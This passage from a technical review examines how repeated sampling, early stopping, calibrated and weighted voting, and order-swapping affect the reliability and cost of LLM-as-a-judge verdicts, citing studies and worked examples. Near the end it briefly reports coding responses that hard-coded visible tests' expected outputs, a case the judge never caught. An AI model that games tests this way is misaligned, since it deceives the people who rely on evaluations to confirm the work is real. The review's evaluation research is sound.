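Yagubyan also estimated how many of the 50 trials were necessary. A simulation repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from an item's 50 verdicts and checked whether each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. Agreement rose quickly with sample size and then flattened. One verdict matched 86.6% of the time on average, three verdicts about 90%, eleven 95% and twenty 97%.

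The number of votes needed varies much more between items than the averages suggest. For the 14 items with a mean flip rate below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 items needed 15 votes to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50. According to the paper's abstract, the number rises from 11 to 15 on high-variance questions, which is misleading because the 15 is for the 90% target, not the 95% one.

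All these percentages measure agreement with the judge's own long-run verdict. Yagubyan calls the mismatches "incorrect outcomes", but the study had no gold labels, so a judge that was wrong on every item could have produced the same curve. Collecting more verdicts also may not make a judge agree more with human raters. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's verdicts failed to recover the human raters' preference on 16 of 23 pairs of AI systems, at every sample size tested.

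Even the 50-trial majority is uncertain on close items. If a judge chooses A with probability 0.54, 50 trials would split 27 to 23 on average, but B would get more votes than A in about 24% of 50-trial sets.

### The gap between the two likeliest verdicts

The number of votes needed can be worked out from the probabilities of the judge's likeliest verdict, p₁, and its second likeliest, p₂. Call the gap between them δ = p₁ − p₂. Each vote raises the first verdict's lead by one with probability p₁, lowers it by one with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves it alone. After n votes,

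average lead = nδ,

standard deviation of the lead = √(n(p₁ + p₂ − δ²)).

The vote returns the wrong one of the two if the lead falls below zero. To keep the chance of that under 5%, the average lead must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

n ≥ 1.645² × (p₁ + p₂ − δ²) / δ².

The more likely verdict's average lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, but the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. So when the gap between the two verdicts' probabilities is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed for the same reliability.

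The table applies this to a judge with two possible verdicts. It uses exact counts where the numbers are too small for the approximation. The last column gives the number of votes needed for a guarantee under Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's bound from the previous section, n ≥ (2/δ²) × log((k − 1)/ε), with k = 2 verdicts and an accepted error ε of 5%.

| Split | Gap δ | Chance that 11 votes find the likelier verdict | Votes needed for 95% | Votes for a guaranteed 95% |
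|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.8 | 99.97% | 3 | 10 |
| 80/20 | 0.6 | 98.8% | 7 | 17 |
| 70/30 | 0.4 | 92.2% | 15 | 38 |
| 60/40 | 0.2 | 75.3% | about 67 | 150 |
| 55/45 | 0.1 | 63.3% | about 270 | 600 |

Settling a 90/10 item takes three votes, while settling a 55/45 item takes about 270. This explains why Yagubyan's harder items were still unsettled after 50 votes. A 55/45 item is rarely worth settling, because reporting a tie or asking a person is cheaper and probably more informative.

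Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, prove that any rule that reliably identifies the likelier of two verdicts needs, on average, at least some constant times log(1/ε)/δ² votes. A stopping rule can save votes only on the easier items.

### Rules that stop early

The safest rule stops as soon as the remaining votes can't change the result. With a budget of 11 and two possible verdicts, that happens when one verdict has six votes, which takes 6.7 votes on average on a 90/10 item and 9.3 on an evenly split one. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) works out the exact stopping point for more complicated votes. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on verdicts from checker models, and it used 5.3 calls per item out of a budget of seven.

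Larger savings require accepting some chance of a different result. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, lets the user set that chance, ε, in advance:

1. Before each call, note which verdict is leading (A) and which is second (B).
2. Call the judge once.
3. Update two scores, both of which start at 1. The first compares A with B. A vote for A multiplies it by 2θ, a vote for B multiplies it by 2(1 − θ), and any other vote leaves it unchanged. Here θ is a guess, between one half and 1, at A's share of the votes that go to either A or B. The second score compares A with all verdicts other than A and B in the same way.
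4. Stop when both scores have reached 1/ε. If the budget runs out first, return the leader without a certificate.

If A and B were equally likely, each vote would leave the first score unchanged on average, because ½ × 2θ + ½ × 2(1 − θ) = 1. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1, is never negative and stays the same on average has at most a probability of ε of ever reaching 1/ε. The user can therefore check after every vote without raising the risk of error above ε. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test does raise the risk of error, because a convincing lead could appear by chance at any of the checks.

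For an ε of 5%, the scores must reach 20. A vote can at most double a score, so even a unanimous judge needs at least five votes, or seven with one of the recommended default settings. On closer items, the expected number of votes is about the same as in the last column of the table, but the user doesn't need to know the gap in advance.

The savings in practice were modest. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered MATH-500 problems and ε was 10%, the rule used an average of 9.7 samples out of a budget of 10, 39.3 out of 50, and 74.9 out of 100. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's.

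Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, use a less cautious rule. The title refers to the result of a majority vote with unlimited samples, which the rule tries to match:

1. Draw an answer and update the counts.
2. Estimate the probability P that the current leader really is the model's most likely answer. To do this, generate 1,000 sets of answer probabilities that fit the counts, reserving a little probability for an answer that hasn't appeared yet, and see how often the leader comes out on top.
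3. Compute the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes support the leader. It is approximately s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers so far.
4. Stop when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold, or at a maximum number of samples, and return the most frequent answer.

After three unanimous votes, the formula with the paper's setting for unseen answers gives P = 97.4% and a Bayes factor of 37, so a rule with a threshold of 30 would stop sampling. The experiments added one to each count, which makes the rule stop even sooner. The certificate would be at most 8, well short of 20. The two differ because the Bayesian rule is based on a prior assumption that unseen answers are unlikely, while the certificate has to hold whatever the true probabilities are.

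With that assumption, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten on MATH-500, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. The saving in tokens was smaller because the rule stops early mostly on easy problems, which have shorter answers. A judge's verdicts may split differently from these mathematical answers.

Liu and colleagues add the option of refusing to answer. Their rule samples until the leading answer's lead looks large enough, then stops after a run of identical answers. It refuses if the sampling budget seems too small to settle the question. With Qwen2.5-7B on school arithmetic, the rule used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight samples per question, but refused 18.8% of the questions. They used a version without a formal guarantee because the guaranteed version could not certify an answer within so small a budget.

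Other methods vary the number of samples per item. For judges that give scores, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that gives more of a fixed sampling budget to the items whose scores vary most. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute method that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise enough. In nine tests, this removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions, which were about whole evaluations rather than the verdict on each item.

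### What it costs to judge 1,000 items

Suppose a judge has to assess 1,000 items and has the same mix of flip rates as GPT-4o-mini in Yagubyan's test. Collecting 11 votes on every item takes 11,000 calls. A simple alternative is to ask three times, accept the verdict if all three votes agree, and otherwise continue to 11 votes and take the majority.

If the likelier of two verdicts has probability p, the first three votes disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), and each disagreement costs eight more calls. The expected number of calls per item is therefore

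3 + 24p(1 − p).

The expected number of calls is 5.2 for a 90/10 item and 8.9 for a 55/45 item. The average over Yagubyan's items is 5.14, treating the observed shares as the true probabilities. About 730 of the 1,000 items stop at three votes, and the total is about 5,140 calls instead of 11,000, or 53% fewer. With prompts of 2,000 tokens and the GPT-5.4 price that Norman and colleagues list, $2.50 per million input tokens, the input would cost about $26 instead of $55. The judge's written reasoning would cost extra in both cases. The cheaper rule is also slower, since the last eight calls can't start until the first three have finished.

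The risk is that all three votes agree on the judge's less likely verdict, which happens with probability (1 − p)³, or 0.1% for a 90/10 item and 9.1% for a 55/45 item. In the example, it would happen on about 17 of the 1,000 items. But the fixed budget of eleven votes would also miss the judge's long-run majority on about 61 items, nearly all of them close. The early-stopping rule would miss it on about 64, while saving nearly 5,900 calls.

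The greater danger is treating a 3–0 vote as certain. On a 55/45 item, the first three votes agree about 26% of the time, and more than a third of those unanimous votes are for the less likely verdict. Unanimity also doesn't protect against systematic error. If a judge is wrong 90% of the time on an item, its first three votes will be unanimously wrong 73% of the time, and the rule will stop sampling there.

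## How should the sampled verdicts be combined?

The usual rule returns the most frequent verdict and discards the margin of victory. With nine votes, a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split both return "A is better", although the narrow split is much weaker evidence of what the judge prefers. The margin doesn't affect the decision if there are only two verdicts, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the judge isn't biased towards either verdict. It matters more when the judge can declare a tie, when the verdicts are scores, or when the judge is biased towards one verdict.

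Votes can also tie. An odd number of votes prevents this only when there are two possible verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of a panel of nine models, found ties such as 4–4–1 on 11 of 1,000 items in a dataset with three possible labels. The study broke these ties with a hash of the votes, which is arbitrary but repeatable. Self-consistency normally returns whichever of the tied answers came first, according to Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. Even gold labels can depend on how ties are broken. On 28 of the 3,000 items that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* took from one collection, the leading labels tied among 100 human annotators, and the official label was whichever one the software had counted first.

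### The mean or the most likely score

Wang, Zhang and Choi avoided counting by reading the judgement distribution directly from the token probabilities, which takes only one call. Instead of the mode, or likeliest score, one can then take the mean, which uses the probability p(k) of every possible score k:

mean = Σ k × p(k).

Suppose the judge gives one response a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, and another response the same scores with probabilities 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. Both responses have a mode of 8, so comparing modes gives a tie. Their means are 8.35 and 7.65, so comparing means favours the first response.

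Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two rules on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs, each with one response labelled as better. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Across four judge models and several ways of prompting them, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time without writing reasoning, accuracy was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean.

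Nearly all of that gain came from ties. The two modes were equal on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean chose the better response 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a point, this adds about 3.7 percentage points to accuracy. When GPT-4o could give any score from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, its modes were equal on 20% of the pairs and the mode's accuracy fell to 81.7%. On that scale, rounding the mean to the nearest whole score produced ties on only 3% of the pairs and 86.5% accuracy.

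*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from newer judges. Across 30 combinations of small open models and datasets, mean scores usually tracked human ratings better than the most likely scores did. With only two possible verdicts, though, the mean and the mode can't disagree, because a verdict with a probability above one half is the most likely one and the mean also leans towards it.

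### Why one chain of reasoning narrows the distribution

Since written reasoning largely settles the verdict, the probabilities that follow it describe only that particular chain. The full distribution is an average over all the chains z that the judge might have written:

p(verdict) = Σ p(z) × p(verdict | z).

Much of the uncertainty in a judge's verdict comes from which chain of reasoning it will write, and a single chain doesn't show that uncertainty. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the mean beat the mode by 4.0 points without written reasoning and by 2.3 points with it. When judges gave scores and Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean, accuracy was higher without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

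That is weak evidence against reasoning in general, because the models are now old and each judge wrote only one brief explanation per item. Repeated sampling averages over many chains of reasoning. With the 0.6-point standard deviation in Yagubyan's test, the average of nine scores has a standard error of 0.2 points.

Sampling is also the only option when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of the GPT-5 series quote an error message stating that these probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned them with reasoning switched off.

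Averaging also did better than voting in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which combined scores from reworded versions of the same prompt. On three datasets, the average score correlated with human ratings at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54, compared with 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44 for the most common score. Accepting a score only if more than half of the prompts agreed on it gave higher correlations (0.63, 0.62 and 0.55), but apparently because this left out the items with no majority. Using the average score for those items gave correlations of 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, so averaging alone was better on two of the three datasets.

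### Calibrating the vote

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a rule for judges that reason before choosing A, B or a tie. It uses all three counts, and a small set of labelled examples determines how to interpret them. The rule works as follows:

1. Ask the judge n times, half of them with the responses swapped, and count the votes n_A, n_B and n_tie.
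2. Compute the margin, s = ½ log((n_A + 1)/(n_B + 1)). It is zero when A and B have equal votes and positive when A leads. Adding one to each count avoids dividing by zero.
3. Compute the tie feature, t = log((n_tie + 1)/(n + 1)). It is always zero or negative, and moves towards zero as the share of tie votes grows.
4. Convert these into u = βs and η = η₀ + γt, where β, η₀ and γ come from the labelled examples.
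5. Compute the probability of each gold label: p(A) = eᵘ/Z, p(B) = e⁻ᵘ/Z and p(tie) = e^η/Z, where Z = eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + e^η makes them add up to 1.
6. Return the verdict with the smallest expected error.

The fifth step adapts the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning differences in strength into probabilities of winning. Roger Davidson extended the model to ties in 1970. The number β controls how much the margin counts, η₀ sets how common ties are in general, and γ controls how much this item's tie votes count.

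For the last step, A counts as +1, a tie as 0 and B as −1, and the error is the absolute difference between the verdict and the gold label. Confusing a win with a tie therefore costs 1 and choosing the wrong winner costs 2. The expected errors are:

- p(tie) + 2p(B) for returning A;
- p(A) + p(B) for returning a tie;
- p(tie) + 2p(A) for returning B.

More simply, the rule returns A if p(A) is above one half, B if p(B) is above one half, and a tie otherwise.

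Dadkhahi and colleagues find β, η₀ and γ by minimising a smoother measure than this error, because the error changes only when a verdict flips and small adjustments to the parameters usually leave it unchanged. For each labelled pair, the smoother measure compares the predicted probabilities of "B" and of "B or tie" with the gold label (1 if it falls in that group, 0 if not) and adds up the squared differences.

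### One count worked through

Suppose 12 votes split into seven for A, three for B and two ties. Then s = ½ log(8/4) = 0.347 and t = log(3/13) = −1.466. The values β = 0.9, e^η₀ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 are close to the averages that Dadkhahi and colleagues found for Chinese–English translation. With these values, u = 0.312, and the three terms are eᵘ = 1.366, e⁻ᵘ = 0.732 and e^η = 0.240. Dividing each term by their sum gives p(A) = 58%, p(B) = 31% and p(tie) = 10%. The expected error is 0.73 for returning A, 0.90 for a tie and 1.27 for B, so the verdict is A.

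On the mathematics task, the average values were much closer to β = 2, e^η₀ = 650 and γ = 1.6. With these numbers, the same 7–3 split has a 96% probability of being a tie. The table shows the results for other splits of 12 votes under both sets of numbers.

| Votes for A / tie / B | Majority vote | Translation settings | Mathematics settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 0 | A | A | A |
| 11 / 0 / 1 | A | A | tie |
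| 7 / 2 / 3 | A | A | tie |
| 5 / 3 / 4 | A | tie | tie |
| 5 / 6 / 1 | tie | A | tie |

With the translation settings, a narrow 5–4 lead becomes a tie. In the last row, six of the 12 votes are ties, but the calibrated rule still returns A because the other votes split 5–1 and gold ties are uncommon in this task. With the mathematics settings, the rule declares a winner only if the vote is unanimous. These settings are rounded averages over many fits, so they illustrate the pattern, but nobody used these exact values.

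### What calibration gained

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the rule on two translation tasks, where the gold label was the majority of six human ratings, and on six tasks from RewardBench 2. Responses in the RewardBench 2 tasks are already marked as accepted or rejected. A pair with one of each has a winner, while two accepted or two rejected responses count as a tie. The table gives the average absolute error for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 4 and 12 votes (lower is better). The second column, calculated from the published label counts, gives the error of calling every pair a tie without using a judge.

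| Task | Always "tie" | Plain vote, 4 → 12 | Calibrated vote, 4 → 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.763 | 0.671 → 0.648 | 0.591 → 0.588 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.817 | 0.549 → 0.527 | 0.506 → 0.497 |
| Factuality | 0.467 | 0.615 → 0.647 | 0.487 → 0.451 |
| Focus | 0.505 | 0.394 → 0.403 | 0.332 → 0.287 |
| Mathematics | 0.502 | 0.360 → 0.384 | 0.306 → 0.285 |
| Precise instructions | 0.500 | 0.498 → 0.552 | 0.451 → 0.414 |
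| Safety | 0.502 | 0.373 → 0.402 | 0.319 → 0.285 |
| Ties | 0.284 | 0.155 → 0.158 | 0.094 → 0.081 |

The calibrated vote had the lowest error on every task and improved with more votes. Plain voting improved on the translation tasks but got worse on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. The same thing happened with two open models as judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B.

The likely reason is that voting converges on the judge's most probable verdict, right or wrong. On the factuality task, 53% of the gold labels were ties, but the plain vote returned a tie only about 6% of the time. On Chinese–English translation, it returned ties on about 49% of pairs, though only 18% of the gold labels were ties. The prompts probably explain part of the difference. The translation prompt made "same" the default verdict, while the RewardBench 2 prompt had the judge select the best response.

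The RewardBench 2 labels may also make plain voting look worse than it is. They count two rejected responses as a tie even if one is less bad, so a judge that prefers the less bad one is marked wrong. On factuality, the plain vote's error was well above that of calling everything a tie, while the calibrated vote's error was only slightly below it with 12 votes and above it with four.

### The price in labels

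The calibrated vote needs gold labels but no model training. Dadkhahi and colleagues calibrated on 5% of each task's pairs, typically 50 to 100. Error fell quickly up to about 60 to 80 examples, then levelled off. On the two tasks they examined most closely, 20 examples were enough to beat plain voting by a wide margin.

These labels have to come from a similar task. Settings fitted on Chinese–English translation worked well for English–German, but not the other way round, and settings rarely transferred between translation and RewardBench 2. The right settings also depend on the judge and the prompt, so anyone who changes either should fit them again. On one set of translations, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties 12.4% of the time with one prompt and 37.6% of the time with another that asked for the same comparison.

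The labels also complicate the comparison with plain voting, which didn't use any. Some of the gain must come from knowing how common ties are. The only other method given the labels used them as examples in the prompt, and it did worse than the calibrated vote on the precise-instructions task. A useful test that is missing is a plain vote with a single adjustable threshold for ties, fitted to the same labels.

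Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the calibrated judge with eight human raters on Chinese–English translation. They left out one rater at a time and measured how often that rater and the judge each matched the majority of the others. The judge did better than four of the eight raters when it used two votes and better than seven when it used 12. The fitted rule had an advantage, since individual raters could not adjust their threshold for calling a tie to match the group's.

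### Giving confident votes more weight

Another approach keeps the vote but lets some samples count for more. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model assess each of its own chains of reasoning. In the version that worked best, a prompt asks the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, and the confidence c is the probability it gives to the token "1". The weight of sample i is then

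w(i) = exp(c(i)/T) / Σ exp(c(j)/T),

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. This T is separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T makes all weights equal, which is a plain vote, while a T close to zero leaves the decision to the single most confident sample. If three votes for A have a confidence of 0.6 and two votes for B have 0.9, A wins when T is 1 but B wins when T is 0.3.

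Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. Plain voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match the accuracy of weighted voting with ten. But when both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by only about 1% in relative terms.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if the model tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and reports exactly those confidences. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every sample for a given question gets the same weight, so the vote doesn't change. In the experiments, the best confidence measure scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure with the lowest calibration error did so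 only 52.2% of the time and was the least useful for voting.

*VecCISC* (2026) develops the idea further by having a critic model score a few representative chains for each answer before the weighted vote.

In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) replace the vote with a score for each sample, such as the average or minimum probability of its tokens, and return the sample with the highest score. They designed this for agents that write commands or choose products, where samples rarely match exactly. When they sampled five shell commands per request, no command had a majority 86% of the time. On a simulated shopping site, ten samples gave a success rate of 24.6% with this method and 18.0% with voting. Verdicts for the same option do match exactly, so there is less reason to expect a gain for judges.

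### Letting the model combine its own samples

A model can also choose among its own samples. In universal self-consistency, the method of Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, the model receives all the sampled responses in one prompt and is asked to select the most consistent one. This extends the approach to summaries and other free text, where votes can't be counted. Where they could be counted, the method did about as well as an ordinary majority vote. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, its accuracy on school arithmetic was 90.2%, against 90.4% for the vote. Accuracy fell with 16 samples, which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting.

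*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) describes generative self-aggregation, in which the model reads its sampled responses and then writes a new one. The new response can combine good steps from several samples, and can in principle be right even if every sample was wrong. A judge using this method would read several of its earlier judgements of the same item and then write another.

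Dadkhahi and colleagues tried all four methods on judge verdicts. The table gives the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged over the eight tasks.

| Method | 4 votes | 12 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated vote | 0.386 | 0.361 |
| Plain majority vote | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| Universal self-consistency | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Soft self-consistency | 0.483 | 0.484 |
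| Generative self-aggregation | 0.498 | 0.490 |

None of the four methods beat plain voting on average. Universal self-consistency did better than plain voting on three of the eight tasks with 12 votes, most clearly on factuality (0.573 against 0.647), but was much worse on English–German translation. Verdicts are easy to count, so asking a model to count them adds a source of error, and the extra information in the written reasoning didn't make up for that.

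The test wasn't entirely fair to confidence weighting. Dadkhahi and colleagues used the average probability of each response's tokens, not the self-assessment that had worked best for Taubenfeld and colleagues, because the judge almost always reported high confidence. Taubenfeld and colleagues had the same problem and chose a low T to magnify small differences. It is still unknown whether that would work for verdicts.

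### Swapping the order

All the sampling methods in that comparison took half of their votes with A first and half with B first. Suppose a judge chooses the better response with probability 0.75 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. If all the votes used the same order, they would mostly be right when the better response came first and mostly wrong when it came second. With an equal split, the better response gets 55% of the votes on average, whether it is A or B. A fixed split is also slightly better than choosing the order at random for each vote. In this example it reduces the variance of the vote count by about 16%, because the number of votes in each order no longer varies by chance.

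Swapping the order of the responses keeps position bias from favouring either one overall, but the bias can still make the votes less informative. Suppose a judge without position bias would choose the better response 70% of the time, and a strong bias raises this to 98% when that response comes first and lowers it to 10% when it comes second. The average across both orders is 54%. The majority still tends to favour the better response, but many more votes are needed to identify it reliably.

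Dadkhahi and colleagues found that, with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, balancing the orders reduced the error from about 0.58 to 0.55 on English–German translation and from about 0.534 to 0.527 on Chinese–English.

The stage at which the two orders are merged also matters. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. Taking a verdict from each order gives one for A and one for B, which looks like a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.65, which favours A. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, using the likeliest verdict and a prompt that allowed ties. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and then merged the two, and 73.1% when they merged the probabilities first. With sampled votes, the equivalent is to count the votes from both orders together instead of finding a winner for each order. The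 drawback is false certainty on close items. Treating the merged choice as a firm prediction raised the mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265.

### Allowing the judge to declare a tie

A judge forced to choose between two equally good responses has to rely on something other than quality, and the order of the responses is an obvious candidate. Dadkhahi and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called ties, each in both orders. Without a tie option, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, a difference of 14.6% of all verdicts. With a tie option, it declared 253 ties and chose the first translation 220 times and the second 199 times, a difference of 3.1%. (Their stated formula leaves out ties, which would make the second figure 5.0%.) Qwen3-Next-80B favoured the second translation by 8.0% without a tie option and showed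 almost no preference with one, even though it declared only 32 ties.

These pairs were the most favourable case for a tie option, because a tie was the right verdict on all of them. The totals may also miss changes on individual pairs, because a judge that switches between "A" and "tie" when the order changes may still choose the two positions equally often.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, looked for such changes by asking four judges to compare summaries of 200 science articles, with the article either before or after the summaries (eight settings in total). Adding an "equal" option reduced complete reversals in seven of the eight settings but increased the total number of changed verdicts in six. With GPT-5-mini and the article first, verdicts changed on 27.1% of pairs without the option and 39.2%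 with it. Complete reversals fell to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% were judged "equal" in one order and given a preference in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "equal", yet its rate of changed verdicts rose from 53.2% to 69.8% with the article first, so the option can alter a judge's behaviour even when the judge rarely uses it.

Zarei and colleagues had the judges compare the summaries on one criterion at a time, such as informativeness or fluency. Combining an "equal" option with a written analysis before each comparison worked better, cutting the changed verdicts by 44% to 65%. However, the same summary then won in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and the judges called most of the rest "equal" both times. The verdicts became more repeatable, but the study had no human labels to show whether the summaries really were equal.

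### Which rule suits which output

For a binary check, such as whether a solution is correct, a majority of an odd number of votes is a sensible default, and Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five. If labelled examples show that the judge is too lenient, it makes sense to require more passing votes. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, with the same probabilities on every item, and half of the solutions are correct. A majority of nine votes is then right only 63% of the time, because it passes most of the wrong solutions. Requiring seven votes out of nine raises this to 86%. A higher threshold can correct for the judge's leniency here because the judge passes correct solutions more often than wrong ones. It wouldn't help with wrong solutions that the judge passes as often as correct ones.

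For a three-way preference, the calibrated vote has the best evidence if there are 50 to 100 labelled pairs from the same task, judge and prompt. Without labels, a plain vote that counts both orders together did as well on average as the more elaborate methods, but its share of ties may mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. If the aim is only to find which of two systems is better overall, the votes for each system can be added up across all pairs without choosing a winner for each pair, which keeps the margin of each vote.

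Numerical scores should be averaged. The average should come from token probabilities if the judge scores without reasoning and the provider reveals them, and from repeated samples otherwise. If the result has to be a whole number, rounding the average is better than taking the most common score. Labels can also be used to measure and correct a judge's average error. If a judge scores 1.5 points too high on average, subtracting 1.5 before applying a pass mark corrects the overall level, but responses that the judge overrates by more than 1.5 points will still score too high.

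## On which tasks does repeated judging help, and by how much?

On most tasks, majority voting raises a judge's accuracy by zero to four percentage points, and about five votes are enough to get nearly all of that gain. A better prompt or more reasoning before the verdict often helps more.

Going from one vote to three changes a judge's chance p of being right on an item by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), according to the earlier formula for adding a pair of votes. Voting therefore helps on tasks where the judge's verdicts on an item vary but are right more often than wrong.

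### Summaries and instructions

SummaC is a collection of six datasets in which a judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming along Australia's east coast, but the summary says it was captured off the "Western Isles", and the human label is "inconsistent". *Rating Roulette* ran three open models on SummaC three times each and measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B.

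Llama's verdicts were by far the least repeatable. If each judge used the two labels about equally often, the published reliability scores mean that two runs disagreed on about 34% of the summaries for Llama, 19% for the DeepSeek model and 11% for Qwen3. Yet Llama gained no more from voting than the DeepSeek model did. By the formula above, Llama was right only about 57% of the time on the summaries where its verdicts varied, so voting could improve its accuracy only a little.

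The claim that switching sampling off (temperature zero) lowers accuracy comes from the same experiment. Without sampling, the three judges scored 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, which is 0.2 to 0.7 points below their average single run. None of these drops is larger than the standard deviation between single runs, so they are weak evidence against temperature zero. The experiment supports voting more strongly, since the majority vote beat the best of the three single runs for both the DeepSeek model and Qwen3.

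SummaC puts the article in the prompt, so the judge doesn't need to know any facts. That may partly explain why voting helps on SummaC but made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse on the factuality task in RewardBench 2.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can rank about seven responses to the same prompt by how well they follow its instructions. Human annotators marked which requirements each response met. The score is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. When the open model GLM-4.6 checked one requirement at a time, it scored 0.422 with one verdict per requirement, 0.460 with three, 0.484 with five and 0.480 with nine. Ignoring ties, the rise from 0.422 to 0.484 means it put 74% of pairs in the right order instead of 71%. Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.285 to 0.296 with five verdicts. It gained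 more when it compared whole responses in pairs, from 0.129 to 0.165, but its ranking was still very poor.

Both models reasoned at length before each verdict. Turning reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.284, a drop more than twice as large as the gain from five votes. Human annotators scored 0.755 on the same task, far higher than either method achieved.

### Hard pairs with one correct answer

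*RTLC — Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (Morandi, 2026) tests a three-stage method on the 350 difficult pairs of JudgeBench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The model is prompted to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in its explanation and then simplify it. It does this ten times at temperature 0.4, then reads all ten attempts and writes a critique that ends in a verdict.

| Method | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
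|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one verdict | 64.6% | – |
| Teaching prompt, one verdict | 74.0% | +9.4 |
| Teaching prompt, majority of ten | 77.7% | +3.7 |
| Teaching prompt, critique of all ten | 78.6% | +0.9 |

Voting accounts for 3.7 of the 14 points, or 13 of the 350 pairs. In three repeat runs on 100 of the pairs, the vote averaged 77.4% and a single verdict averaged 73.6%, so the gain looks real.

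The 9.4 points for the prompt are harder to interpret because the plain prompt let the model answer only A or B, so the comparison mixes the effect of the teaching method with the effect of letting the model reason at all. In a pilot on 50 pairs, the teaching prompt did 3 to 7 points better than the other prompts Morandi tried, including "let's think step by step", but that is a difference of only two to four pairs.

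There is little evidence that the final critique helps. It gained three pairs overall. Morandi also reports that the critique disagreed with the vote on 24 pairs and was right on 18 of them, which would be a net gain of 12, so the two figures can't both be correct. The token figures are also inconsistent. Morandi says the full method uses 47 times as many output tokens as the plain prompt, but the paper's counts are about 6,500 for the full method and 5 for the plain prompt, a ratio of about 1,300.

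Morandi went through the 75 pairs that the full method still got wrong. About a quarter were coding pairs in which one response had hard-coded the visible tests' expected outputs. The judge missed this in all ten attempts because it read the code without running it.

Newer judges may gain less from voting. Norman and colleagues measured how often a judge's single run at temperature zero matches its own majority verdict on JudgeBench. The rate was 98.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 93.5% for GPT-4.1. A vote can't change accuracy by more than the share of verdicts it overturns, so in that setting voting could add at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini, 1.4 for Claude and 6.5 for GPT-4.1. Sampling at a higher temperature could raise these limits.

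The small model Qwen 3 8B also matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time, but its verdict changed on 36.7% of the pairs when the responses swapped places.

### Three votes or longer reasoning

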